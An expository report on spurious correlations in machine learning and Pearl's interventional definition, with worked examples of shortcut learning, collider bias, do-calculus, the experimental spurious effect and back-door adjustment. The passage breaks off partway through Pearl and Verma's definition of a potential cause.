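# Spurious correlations in machine learning and Pearl's causal definition

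## Correlation, prediction and causal graphs

A spurious correlation is an association between two variables that does not come from either one causing the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his co-authors made the idea exact by asking what happens when someone sets one of the variables from outside. Spurious correlations matter in machine learning because a model learns whatever helps it predict. The usual example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels stand on sand, so the classifier can tell them apart by the colour of the ground. It is accurate on its test set because the test photographs pair animals with ground in the same way, but it labels a cow in a desert as a camel because the cow is standing on sand.

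Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed this classifier as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where it fails on cows on sandy beaches. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) describe a version with cows in the desert and camels on pasture. Both versions are based on a real but very small observation. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) reported the tags that Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, gave to three photographs of cows and none of camels. Clarifai tagged a pasture scene "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two beach scenes, its five most confident tags included "water" and "beach", and in one case "mammal", but never "cow".

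### Features, labels and ordinary training

The label is the outcome the model has to predict, here "cow" or "camel". A feature is any property of the input that can affect the prediction, such as the animal's shape, the colour of the ground or the brightness of the sky. An image classifier receives pixels and labels rather than a list of features, and training determines which properties of the pixels it uses.

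Training starts from photographs that people have already labelled. For each one, the training program compares the model's prediction with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, so as to bring the average loss down, and repeats this many times. For $n$ photographs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ordinary training looks for

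$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one photograph. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, often shortened to ERM. Every photograph has the same weight in the sum, and nothing in the formula depends on why a feature goes with a label. A model that lowers the average by means of the ground is exactly as good, on this measure, as a model that lowers it by the same amount by means of the animal.

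The developer does care about the difference between the animal's shape and the colour of the ground. The animal's shape is the core feature, because the task is about its relation to the label. The colour of the ground is a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data through a correlation that can fail elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls the core feature the "intended feature". The name fits because which feature is core depends on the intended task as well as the pixels. If the same photographs were labelled "pasture" and "desert", the ground would be the core feature and the animal would be the shortcut.

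A group is the set of all cases that share one label and one value of the shortcut. Two animals and two kinds of ground make four groups. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, built an artificial version of the problem that puts numbers on them. Their cases are not photographs but short lists of numbers, some standing for the animal and some for the ground. In one of their three datasets half the cases are cows, and the ground matches the animal 97% of the time. Out of 10,000 cases, that comes on average to:

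| Group | Cases | Answer of a rule that uses only the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 4,850 | Cow (right) |
| Cow on sand | 150 | Camel (wrong) |
| Camel on sand | 4,850 | Camel (right) |
| Camel on grass | 150 | Cow (wrong) |

The ground-only rule gets 97% of the cases right but misclassifies every cow on sand. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, where the shortcut gives the wrong label. They make up only 3% of the cases, so classifying them correctly does little to reduce the total loss that ordinary training minimises.

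### Why a random split hides the fault

Developers check their models on fresh data by setting aside part of the labelled data before training and measuring accuracy on that part afterwards. This held-out test catches a model that has merely memorised its training photographs, but it misses the cow classifier because of how the developer picks the photographs to set aside.

Researchers usually pick the test photographs at random. Each photograph then has the same chance of landing in the test set regardless of what it shows, so the test set has the same correlations as the training set, apart from small random differences. If 2,000 of the 10,000 cases above go into the test set, about 60 of them will come from the minority groups, which is 3% again. The ground-only rule scores about 97% on both the training and test sets. A model that used the animal's shape and misread 3% of the animals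 for some unrelated reason, such as blur, would get the same score, so we couldn't use the score to distinguish the two.

The test set contains evidence of the fault. Scoring the cows on sand separately would reveal it, but the average score hides it. If every cow in the collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, there would be no exceptions to score, however the developer divided the data.

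Geirhos and colleagues ran a small experiment of that extreme kind, training a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position. They point out that at least three rules pass the original test equally well (going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and that testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

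What separates them is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. Not every shift will do. In the scheme of Aubin and colleagues, raising the share of cows from 50% to 70% leaves the ground-only rule at 97%, because its accuracy depends only on how often ground and animal match. Bring the matching down to 50% and its accuracy drops to 50% as well. When they shuffled the ground values at random among the test cases, models from ordinary training erred on 47% of this dataset, barely better than the 50% that the ground alone would give. (They had also made the numbers for the animal a hundred times smaller than the numbers for the ground, which makes the animal hard to learn, so the result shows what can happen and not what usually does.)

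A developer can build some distribution shift into a test by splitting the data by a meaningful variable, such as location. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras at ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new ones. The error rate was roughly twice as high at the new locations. The mix of species was similar, so it probably did not cause the increase. But the background, lighting and camera angle all changed with the location, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

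Random shuffling discards information about which patterns hold across different sources of data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits collected from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This makes the test score steadier, but it also removes the record of which patterns held from one writer to the next. A developer would need that record to guess which patterns will hold for a new writer.

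### Three patterns in a causal graph

So far, the correlation between ground and animal is only an observed pattern in the data, and explaining it requires a notation for causes. A causal graph is a diagram with variables as points and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Three patterns, each with two end variables and one in the middle, explain most of how correlations behave in such a graph.

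For each pattern, it matters what happens when the analyst holds the middle variable fixed, which means comparing only cases in which that variable has the same value. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, a guide for medical researchers, calls this conditioning and includes in it restricting the sample, dividing it into strata and adjusting by regression. The analyst only chooses which cases to compare and changes nothing in the world.

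Drought spoils the harvest, and a poor harvest raises the price of bread, which forms the **chain** drought → harvest → price. Drought and price are correlated. If drought affects the price in no other way, the correlation disappears when we hold the harvest fixed by looking only at years with equally good harvests. But drought does cause higher bread prices, so a correlation that vanishes when a third variable is held fixed can still be causal.

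Two variables can correlate because they share a common cause. Warm weather increases ice-cream sales. It also increases burglaries, perhaps because people leave windows open. The causal graph is ice cream ← warmth → burglaries. Ice-cream sales and burglaries correlate although neither affects the other, and the correlation disappears among days of equal temperature.

Holding a variable fixed can reverse the sign of a correlation. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, imagine students among whom smokers get higher grades than non-smokers overall, but lower grades within every age group. This can happen if older students both smoke more and score better. Smokers' greater average age then raises their overall grades, while smoking, or something else associated with it, lowers them. Comparing students of the same age removes the age difference, so the correlation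 between smoking and grades becomes negative.

In both the chain (drought, harvest, price) and the common cause (ice cream, warmth, burglaries), the end variables correlate, and the correlation disappears when the middle variable is held fixed. The correlations among the three variables are therefore not enough to tell the two structures apart. They differ in the direction of one arrow, which has to be determined another way, such as by an experiment or from knowledge of how the world works.

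When two variables have a **common effect**, both arrows point into it, and conditioning on it can create a correlation rather than remove one. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections occur independently, and either one sends a person to the clinic: ear infection → clinic visit ← throat infection. The two infections are uncorrelated in the whole population but correlated among the clinic's patients, because a patient without an ear infection must have come for some other reason, which makes a throat infection more likely.

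A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. In a population of 10,000 people, 10% have an ear infection and, independently, 10% have a throat infection. Everyone with either infection goes to the clinic, and nobody else does. Then 900 patients have only an ear infection, 900 have only a throat infection and 100 have both. So 10% of patients with an ear infection also have a throat infection, compared with 100% of patients without an ear infection. An analyst who saw only the clinic's files would find a strong negative correlation between the two illnesses, even though they are independent in the whole population.

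Epidemiologists call the middle variable of this pattern a collider. *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* explains that a collider blocks association along its path until someone conditions on it, which opens the path. Controlling for every available variable can therefore create a correlation as well as remove one.

### Where non-causal correlations come from

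Two variables can correlate without either causing the other through chance, through a common cause or through selection.

Variables can be correlated by chance, especially in small samples. Bell and Wang give the example of the phase of the moon and air pollution, which are correlated in one sample but not in a new one. For two unrelated variables, the correlation coefficient (a measure that runs from −1 to 1) typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a sample of $n$ cases, or 0.1 with 100 cases and 0.01 with 10,000. More data reduces chance correlations, but slowly, and it helps less when a model can choose among very many features. Out of 1,000 irrelevant features, about 50 will pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance.

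A common cause could easily produce the cow data. In wet climates grass grows and farmers keep cows, while in dry climates the ground is sand and herders keep camels. Climate then influences both the animal and the ground, so the two are correlated before anyone takes a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues take roughly this view when they trace many shortcuts to natural relationships, such as cows usually grazing on grassland.

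Selection is a common-effect pattern in which the middle variable is inclusion in the dataset. Because a dataset contains only the cases that were included, anyone who analyses it has already held inclusion fixed, often without noticing. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argues that this structure underlies a range of biases that epidemiologists had described separately. The clinic is an instance, and so is any study that draws its subjects only from hospital patients. Photographs would be selected by taste, since people take and share pictures of cows that look the way cows are supposed to look, and a cow on a beach is less likely to end up in the collection. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the grass behind their cows to a "selection bias". Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, extend the term to small datasets,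 imbalanced groups and sampling noise, part of which is classed as chance in this report.

Climate and taste probably both contribute to the correlation in the cow photographs, and the table of four groups would look the same whichever contributed more. Adding more photographs from the same sources would not remove either effect, which is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that shortcuts persist in very large datasets. Photographing animals at random, wherever they happen to be, would remove the part of the correlation that comes from taste but leave the part that comes from climate. To learn which part is larger, a developer has to find out how the photographs came to be in the collection, because this cannot be determined from the photographs alone.

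## Defining a spurious correlation by intervention

Calling the correlation between grass and cows spurious means claiming that neither causes the other. Statisticians used the term for decades without agreeing on what a cause is. The main definitions proposed before Pearl's each left part to the reader's judgement.

### The term before Pearl

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the term "spurious correlation" in 1897 for a problem with ratios. An early textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, illustrates it with three bones. Someone measures them in many skeletons, then groups the measurements in threes at random, so that the lengths in a group are unrelated. Dividing two of the lengths by the third gives two ratios that correlate, probably at close to 0.5. They correlate because they have the same denominator, so a group with an unusually short third bone gets two large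 ratios. The correlation is about 0.5 if the three lengths vary by the same percentage, because about half of the variation in each ratio then comes from the denominator.

Pearson also applied the word "spurious" to mixed populations. *Pearson's Shock*, a slide from one of Pearl's lectures, quotes him on groups that show no "organic correlation" individually but do show a correlation when pooled. For example, giraffes are taller than rhinos and see better, so height and eyesight correlate in a mixed herd, even if the two traits develop independently in each species. But Pearson's distinction between spurious and organic correlation only helps readers who already know which correlations are organic.

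Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Pearson and G. Udny Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since. Yule's best-known example comes from *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). From 1866 to 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.9512. For 46 yearly figures, the usual formula puts a typical chance correlation at about 0.147. The observed correlation was more than six times that, too large to be an accident by this formula, but Yule still thought it was one. He imagined an enthusiast crediting both declines to the progress of science, and he refused to treat the passage of time as a cause in its own right.

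He argued that the fault was in the formula, which assumes that each year's figure is independent of the one before, but both of his series drifted slowly downwards. To show how much this matters, he took two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a whole cycle their correlation is zero. Over a very short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is almost always close to +1 or −1. A short record of two slow-moving quantities can therefore show a near-perfect correlation that would disappear in a longer record.

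Yule relied on common sense to decide that marriages and deaths were not "in any sort of way, however indirect, causally related". His criterion, that a spurious correlation would fade with a longer record, also misses correlations produced by a common cause. Ice-cream sales and burglaries would stay correlated for as long as warm weather affected both.

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *Spurious Correlation* (1954) that an analyst cannot tell from two variables alone whether their correlation is genuine. The analyst has to add other variables and equations, then assume enough about this wider system to work out its parameters. The correlation is genuine if the two original variables are causally related in the wider system. The analyst therefore has to specify the causal order, meaning which variables determine which, before judging the correlation. Simon worked with linear equations,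 where an effect is a coefficient, and left open what an effect is when variables are related in other ways.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to derive causal relations from probabilities in a 1956 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains his idea using a barometer. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and brings a storm, so falling mercury predicts storms. Among days with the same drop in pressure, however, the mercury doesn't help predict a storm. Reichenbach said that the pressure "screens off" the mercury from the storm. His common cause principle holds that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other.

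The principle has known exceptions. Two events may have two separate common causes, so fixing one leaves the correlation due to the other. The events may also overlap, such as a dart landing in one region of a board and landing in another region that nearly coincides with it. Some quantum measurements also violate the principle. Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, adds that it does not cover correlations due to selection, such as the one between ear and throat infections at the clinic.

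Reichenbach also defined causation in terms of screening off. In his definition, an event causes a later one if it makes the later one more likely and no event earlier than or simultaneous with the first screens the two off from each other. He needed the time order because the middle event in a causal chain screens off the two ends, just as a common cause does. His probabilities cannot express the obvious experiment of pushing the barometer's mercury down by hand to see whether a storm comes.

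### Pearl's line between association and cause

Pearl's survey article *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) distinguishes associational concepts, which can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables alone (how often each combination of their values occurs), from causal concepts, which cannot. Correlation, regression and conditional independence are associational, while effect, confounding and intervention are causal. Pearl also classified spurious correlation as causal.

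Pearl argues that a distribution describes the world under present conditions, whereas a causal claim is about what would happen if somebody changed them. The laws of probability contain no rule for how a distribution changes when someone alters part of the world. In his example, a doctor cannot determine from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

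In an invented example, two hospitals contribute 1,000 chest X-rays each. (Zech and colleagues studied a related real case in pneumonia X-rays.) Radiographers place a small metal marker on some of the plates before taking the picture. Hospital 1 does this for 90% of its X-rays, and 60% of its patients have pneumonia. Hospital 0 does it for 10%, and 20% of its patients have pneumonia. The radiographers don't consider whether the patient is ill, and the marker has no effect on disease.

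| | Marked X-rays | Ill among them | Unmarked X-rays | Ill among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 900 | 540 | 100 | 60 |
| Hospital 0 | 100 | 20 | 900 | 180 |
| Both | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 1,000 | 240 (24%) |

Suppose an analyst has only the bottom row. It fits the true story, in which the hospital influences both the marker and the patient's chance of being ill. It fits equally well a story in which the marker causes pneumonia, raising the risk from 24% to 56%. If the hospitals stopped using markers, the overall rate of pneumonia would stay at 40% in the true story but fall to 24% in the other. Any formula that takes only the joint distribution of marker and illness gives the same result for both stories, so it can't show whether the correlation is spurious.

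Even with the other two rows, the analyst can't tell a chain from a common cause, since both produce the same correlations. The full table also fits the chain marker → hospital → illness, which we reject only because we know that metal markers don't move patients between hospitals.

Pearl gives a related argument about confounding. He reasons that if we could define a confounder by its correlations, we could find the confounders in ordinary data, adjust for them and estimate causal effects without any causal assumption. He takes this to be impossible and concludes that the definition must fail. Someone who doubts that it is impossible has no reason to accept the argument as it stands. The hospital table fills this gap, because it shows one distribution with several different causal answers. Pearl also gives a direct counterexample to the usual statistical definition, on which a confounder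 is anything that correlates with both the supposed cause and the outcome. Any variable on the causal path between them also correlates with both. The harvest, for example, correlates with both drought and the price of bread, but it is not a confounder, because drought affects the price through the harvest.

A larger sample would not help either. Pearl notes that analysts' disagreement tends to shrink as data accumulate if it comes from different prior beliefs about a statistical quantity, but remains at any sample size if it comes from different causal assumptions.

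This appears to conflict with Pearl's own work, since he also helped develop methods that infer some causal arrows from observational data, including a test for spurious association. He answers that these methods assume "faithfulness", which roughly means that causal influences never cancel one another so exactly that a correlation disappears. Faithfulness is an assumption about the causal structure, so such a test still needs a causal premise.

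### Structural equations and do(x)

Stating a causal premise takes more than ordinary algebra. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright wrote the relation between a disease $x$ and its symptom $y$ as

$$y = \beta x + u_Y$$

where $u_Y$ stands for everything else that affects the symptom. But the same equation can be rearranged to $x = (y - u_Y)/\beta$, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. Wright therefore drew a diagram beside his equations, with an arrow from disease to symptom and none back.

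Structural equations make this direction part of how we read them. The variable on the left gets its value from those on the right, and never the other way round. They need not be linear. With $h$ for the hospital, $m$ for the marker and $y$ for pneumonia, the two-hospital example becomes

$$h = f_H(u_H), \qquad m = f_M(h, u_M), \qquad y = f_Y(h, u_Y)$$

The three $u$ terms are background factors, and in this example they are independent of one another. The third equation leaves out $m$, which amounts to claiming that the marker has no effect on pneumonia. Pearl makes the same point about diagrams, where a missing arrow rules out an effect, while an arrow only allows for one, which the data may show to be of any size, including zero.

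To represent the intervention $do(m = 1)$, we replace the equation for $m$ with $m = 1$ and keep the other equations. At the hospitals, this corresponds to requiring a marker on every X-ray. Pearl defines $P(y \mid do(m))$ as the probability of $y$ in the altered model. A randomised experiment measures the same probability, because randomising the marker also removes its dependence on the hospital. The definition assumes that the equations are autonomous, meaning that replacing one leaves the others unchanged. If requiring markers changed which patients hospital 1 admitted, the altered model would give the wrong answer.

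The calculation is short. In the original model the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

$$P(h, m, y) = P(h)\,P(m \mid h)\,P(y \mid h)$$

The intervention removes the factor $P(m \mid h)$, because the hospital no longer decides who gets a marker. Adding up over the two hospitals gives

$$P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{marker})) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.40$$

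When we merely observe a marker, we have to weight the hospitals by how likely each is to have produced a marked X-ray:

$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{marker}) = 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

Only the weights differ. Finding a marker on an X-ray is evidence that the X-ray came from hospital 1, where pneumonia is common, but adding a marker is not, because it doesn't change where the X-ray came from.

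### The experimental spurious effect

The gap between these two probabilities measures how much of what we learn from seeing $x$ would be lost if we set $x$ instead. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, call it the experimental spurious effect:

$$\text{Exp-SE}_x(y) = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid do(x))$$

Earlier writers had mostly used this quantity to ask whether it was zero, as a test for confounding. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that its size is worth knowing too, and they use it to split up an observed difference. Take two values of a variable, $x_1$ and $x_0$. The observed difference in the outcome is $P(y \mid x_1) - P(y \mid x_0)$. The total effect is the difference that remains when someone sets the variable, $P(y \mid do(x_1)) - P(y \mid do(x_0))$. Adding and subtracting the two $do$ terms gives

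$$\underbrace{P(y \mid x_1) - P(y \mid x_0)}_{\text{observed difference}} = \underbrace{P(y \mid do(x_1)) - P(y \mid do(x_0))}_{\text{total effect}} + \text{Exp-SE}_{x_1}(y) - \text{Exp-SE}_{x_0}(y)$$

This is arithmetic, so it holds in any causal model, but assigning values to the $do$ terms requires causal assumptions.

At the two hospitals, $P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{no marker}))$ is also 0.40, because removing the markers does not change which patients are ill. The total effect is therefore zero. The spurious effect is 0.56 − 0.40 = +0.16 for a marker and 0.24 − 0.40 = −0.16 for no marker. The observed difference of 0.32 is 0 + 0.16 − (−0.16), so the spurious terms account for all of it.

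Suppose now that the hospitals swap habits. Hospital 1 marks 10% of its X-rays and hospital 0 marks 90%, while their patients stay the same. A marked X-ray now comes from hospital 0 nine times out of ten, and

$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{marker}) = 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.24$$

The probability of illness without a marker rises to 0.56, so the observed difference changes from +0.32 to −0.32. But $P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{marker}))$ is still 0.40, because the swap changed only $P(m \mid h)$, the factor that the intervention removes. A classifier that had learned to predict "pneumonia" whenever it detected a marker would be right on 66% of the original X-rays and 34% after the swap, although nothing about pneumonia had changed.

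A $do$ probability can still depend on the mix of patients. If hospital 1 supplied 80% of the X-rays instead of half, $P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{marker}))$ would be 0.52, since more of the patients would be ill whatever the radiographers did. The effect of the marker would still be zero, because $P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{no marker}))$ would also rise to 0.52.

The experimental spurious effect does not always match the definition of a spurious correlation, and the biggest mismatch arises when $y$ causes $x$. Pneumonia causes fever, so fever predicts pneumonia, but lowering the fever with a drug does not cure the pneumonia. The gap between observing a fever and setting it by intervention is therefore large even though the correlation is causal. Before calling a correlation spurious, we have to check both whether $x$ causes $y$ and whether $y$ causes $x$. The answer affects which features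 a model should use, since many features are effects of the label.

Chance correlations are another exception. The probabilities in the formula describe a whole population, so the gap is zero if two variables are independent in that population. Yule's marriages and deaths would show a gap only if we treated the 46 years as the whole population.

When a correlation comes from selection, it matters which population each probability describes. At the ear, nose and throat clinic, 10% of patients with an ear infection also had a throat infection, compared with 100% of patients without an ear infection. In the whole population, the rate of throat infections would stay at 10% whether we gave everyone an ear infection or prevented all ear infections. If we take the observed probabilities from the clinic's files and the $do$ probabilities from the whole population, the gap is zero for people with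 an ear infection and +0.90 for people without one. These gaps account for the entire difference of −0.90 between patients with and without an ear infection. This use extends the formula, because Plecko and Bareinboim observe and intervene on the same population, and the spurious terms they break down further come from common causes.

### Correlations that are partly causal

The marker is an easy case because it has no causal effect. Many correlations combine a real effect with a spurious part. Plecko and Bareinboim mention workers exposed to a hazardous material, whose cancer rates may also reflect other job hazards and their lifestyles. We can't classify such a correlation as simply spurious or not, but we can still ask how much of it is spurious.

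Replacing the marker with a feeding tube, which could plausibly cause pneumonia, shows the split in numbers. Hospital 1 again uses it for 90% of patients and hospital 0 for 10%, and each hospital chooses those patients at random. The tube raises the risk of pneumonia by 10 percentage points at each hospital, from 50% to 60% at hospital 1 and from 20% to 30% at hospital 0.

| | With tube | Without tube | Difference |
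|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Risk when someone sets it, $do$ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Experimental spurious effect | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0.24 |

The tube causes 0.10 of the observed difference of 0.34, and the other 0.24 arises because the hospital with the sicker patients uses more tubes. A model that predicts pneumonia from the tube uses both parts, and its training data contain no label that distinguishes them.

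The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the hospitals swap how often they use tubes, the observed risk is 0.33 with a tube and 0.47 without one. The total effect is still +0.10, but the spurious part is now −0.24, so the observed difference is −0.14. Patients with tubes look safer overall even though the tube is harmful at both hospitals. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it also appeared among the students who smoked. It would be a mistake to read the spurious part as a percentage of the correlation, because it can be larger than the whole and have the opposite sign. At some intermediate pattern of tube use, the two parts would cancel exactly and leave no correlation between the tube and the illness it causes, which is the sort of coincidence that faithfulness rules out.

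Wright's linear equations have their own version of the split. Pearl shows that if $x$ and $y$ are on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $y = \beta x + u_Y$, then

$$\text{Cov}(X, Y) = \beta + \text{Cov}(U_X, U_Y)$$

On this scale, the covariance on the left is the correlation coefficient. The coefficient $\beta$ is the causal part, and the covariance of the background factors is the spurious part. A correlation of 0.5 could come from an effect of 0.3 and background factors that covary by 0.2, from an effect of 0.5 and unrelated background factors, or from no effect and background factors that covary by 0.5. The correlation alone gives one equation with two unknowns. To solve it, an analyst can run an experiment or make a defensible assumption about the background factors.

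Plecko and Bareinboim applied their method to COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to rate how likely people are to reoffend. They asked how race relates to a high-risk rating, with sex and age as the sources of spurious variation. For white people, the experimental spurious effect was −0.026 ± 0.004. The share of white people rated high-risk was thus 2.6 percentage points lower than the share of the whole population that would be rated high-risk, according to their causal model, if everyone's race were set to white without changing anyone's sex or age.

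They then divided the −0.026 between sex and age. In effect, the calculation first gives the white people in the data the whole population's ratio of men to women, while keeping the ages typical of white men and white women. This accounts for −0.004. Giving them the whole population's ages as well accounts for the other −0.022, or about 85% of the total. One possible explanation is that the white people were older on average and the program rated older people as less risky.

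We cannot tell from these figures how much of the racial gap in ratings is spurious, because that would require the corresponding term for non-white people and the total effect, and Plecko and Bareinboim give neither. The estimate also depends heavily on their causal graph. A hospital could check the feeding-tube calculation by assigning tubes at random across both sites, but nobody can assign race at random. A critic who thinks the graph omits a common cause of race and risk rating, such as the neighbourhood a person was born in, therefore cannot settle the question by experiment.

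## Testing whether a correlation in the data is spurious

The strongest test of whether metal markers cause pneumonia would be an experiment that assigns them to patients at random, which a hospital could easily do. Such an experiment is impossible for some variables, such as race. Without an experiment, an analyst who knows the common cause can compare cases that share the same value of it. If the common cause is unknown, the analyst can still learn something from which variables in the data are independent of each other, but only by making stronger assumptions.

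### Experiments

In the experiment, the staff toss a coin for each X-ray and place a marker if it lands heads. The hospital then doesn't affect which X-rays are marked, so marked and unmarked X-rays come from the same mix of patients, apart from chance. If the marker has no effect and each group has 1,000 X-rays, about 400 patients in each would have pneumonia, and the two rates would typically differ by about 2 percentage points by chance. If the marker caused the whole observed difference of 32 points, the experiment would almost certainly detect it.

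The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that even a randomised drug trial relies on the causal assumption that a randomly assigned treatment will be correlated with recovery only if it affects recovery. Few researchers would dispute this assumption, but without it a correlation between treatment and recovery in the trial would not show that the drug works.

An experiment tests for causation in only one direction, and the effect may run the other way, as when pneumonia causes fever. So before calling the marker's correlation spurious, the hospital also has to check that radiographers don't mark more plates when patients look ill. It can't give people pneumonia at random, so it has to ask the radiographers or use a weaker test than an experiment.

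### Adjusting for a common cause

To decide which variables to hold fixed, an analyst needs a rule for reading correlations off a causal graph. A path is a series of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path can carry a correlation and a blocked path cannot. Holding a set of variables $S$ fixed blocks a path if either

- the path contains a chain $a \to b \to c$ or a common cause $a \leftarrow b \to c$, and the middle variable $b$ is in $S$, or
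- the path contains a common effect $a \to b \leftarrow c$, and neither $b$ nor anything that $b$ influences is in $S$.

If a set of variables $S$ blocks every path between two variables in a causal graph, $S$ "d-separates" them. The two variables are then independent conditional on $S$, whatever equations the arrows represent.

In *Probabilistic Reasoning*, Pearl (2019) illustrates the rule with a lawn. The season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, either of them wets the grass, and wet grass is slippery. Two paths connect sprinkler and rain. The path through the season is open until we hold the season fixed, and the path through the wet grass is blocked because wet grass is a common effect. So sprinkler and rain are independent within a season. But if we also hold slipperiness fixed, they become dependent, because slipperiness is an effect of wet grass. For example, if the lawn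 is slippery and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained.

To find the effect of $x$ on $y$, we want to keep the paths that lead forwards from $x$ and block the "back-door" paths, which start with an arrow into $x$. In *The Mathematics of Causal Relations* (2010), Pearl gives two conditions for a set $S$ that does this: $S$ contains nothing that $x$ influences, and $S$ blocks every back-door path from $x$ to $y$. When both hold,

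$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_s P(y \mid x, s)\,P(s)$$

To apply the adjustment formula, the analyst compares cases within each value of $S$, then averages the results, weighting each value by how common it is overall. $S$ doesn't have to include the common cause itself. If nobody recorded the season, adjusting for rain still gives the sprinkler's effect on slipperiness, because the only back-door path runs from the sprinkler through the season and rain to the wet grass.

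The hospital marker has one back-door path, marker ← hospital → illness, and holding the hospital fixed blocks it. Within each hospital, marked and unmarked patients are equally likely to be ill, so the formula gives the 40% risk already calculated, whether or not someone places a marker. If illness rates within a hospital had differed by more than chance allows, the graph would have been wrong, because it implies that marker and illness are independent within each hospital. Pearl's survey describes such implied independences as the main way ordinary data can refute a causal graph.

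They can't confirm one, though. The same data also fit the chain marker → hospital → illness. In that case, the marker's true effect would be the full 32 points, and adjusting for the hospital would wrongly reduce it to zero. The first back-door condition rules out this adjustment because the marker would influence the hospital, but you can't apply the condition without already knowing the direction of that arrow.

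Holding the known common cause fixed may also not be enough. In one of Pearl's graphs, a variable is a common cause on one path and a common effect on another. The hospital could be such a variable. Suppose people from the eastern district tend to go to hospital 1, and so do older people. Ambulance crews in the eastern district attach their own markers, and older people are more often ill. Holding the hospital fixed blocks the path marker ← hospital → illness but opens the path marker ← district → hospital ← age → illness. The analyst has to hold the district or age fixed as well.

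Adjusting for a common effect can create a correlation, as looking only at the clinic's patients did for ear and throat infections. Hospital 1 has 900 marked X-rays and 100 unmarked ones, and 60% of each group come from patients with pneumonia. Suppose a panel reviews every X-ray that has a marker or shows pneumonia, which leaves out only the 40 unmarked X-rays without pneumonia. Among the reviewed X-rays, 60% of the marked ones show pneumonia, compared with 100% of the unmarked ones. An analyst who adjusts for review would wrongly conclude that markers protect patients from pneumonia.

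Selecting data based on an effect of the common effect distorts the correlation in a similar way. If the archive keeps 90% of the reviewed X-rays and 10% of the others, then 60% of the marked X-rays in the archive show pneumonia, compared with 93% of the unmarked ones.

### Patterns of independence

Adjustment requires a causal graph. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) asked how much of that graph an analyst could recover from the data. They proved that two graphs allow the same distributions if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same common effects of unlinked causes. A chain and a common cause therefore allow the same distributions, while a common effect allows different ones, so an analyst can infer the direction of some arrows from the data.

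For each pair of variables, Pearl and Verma's procedure searches for a set of other variables that makes the two independent when held fixed. If no such set exists, it links the pair. It then examines each pair of unlinked variables that share a neighbour. If holding the neighbour fixed makes the pair dependent, both links become arrows pointing into the neighbour. The directions of some remaining links then follow, because the opposite direction would create a cycle or another common effect. Pearl recounts in *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (2013) that he and Verma developed this approach between 1988 and 1992, while a group at Carnegie Mellon University arrived at almost identical algorithms.

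Pearl and Verma also defined what such patterns can establish about a single pair of variables. *Pearls of Causality #9*, a blog post on Pearl's book, sets out the definitions in full. In them, a "context" is a possibly empty set of other observed variables held at particular values.

- $X$ is a potential cause of $Y$ if they are dependent in every context and, in some context, a third variable $Z$ is independent of $X$ but dependent on $Y$.
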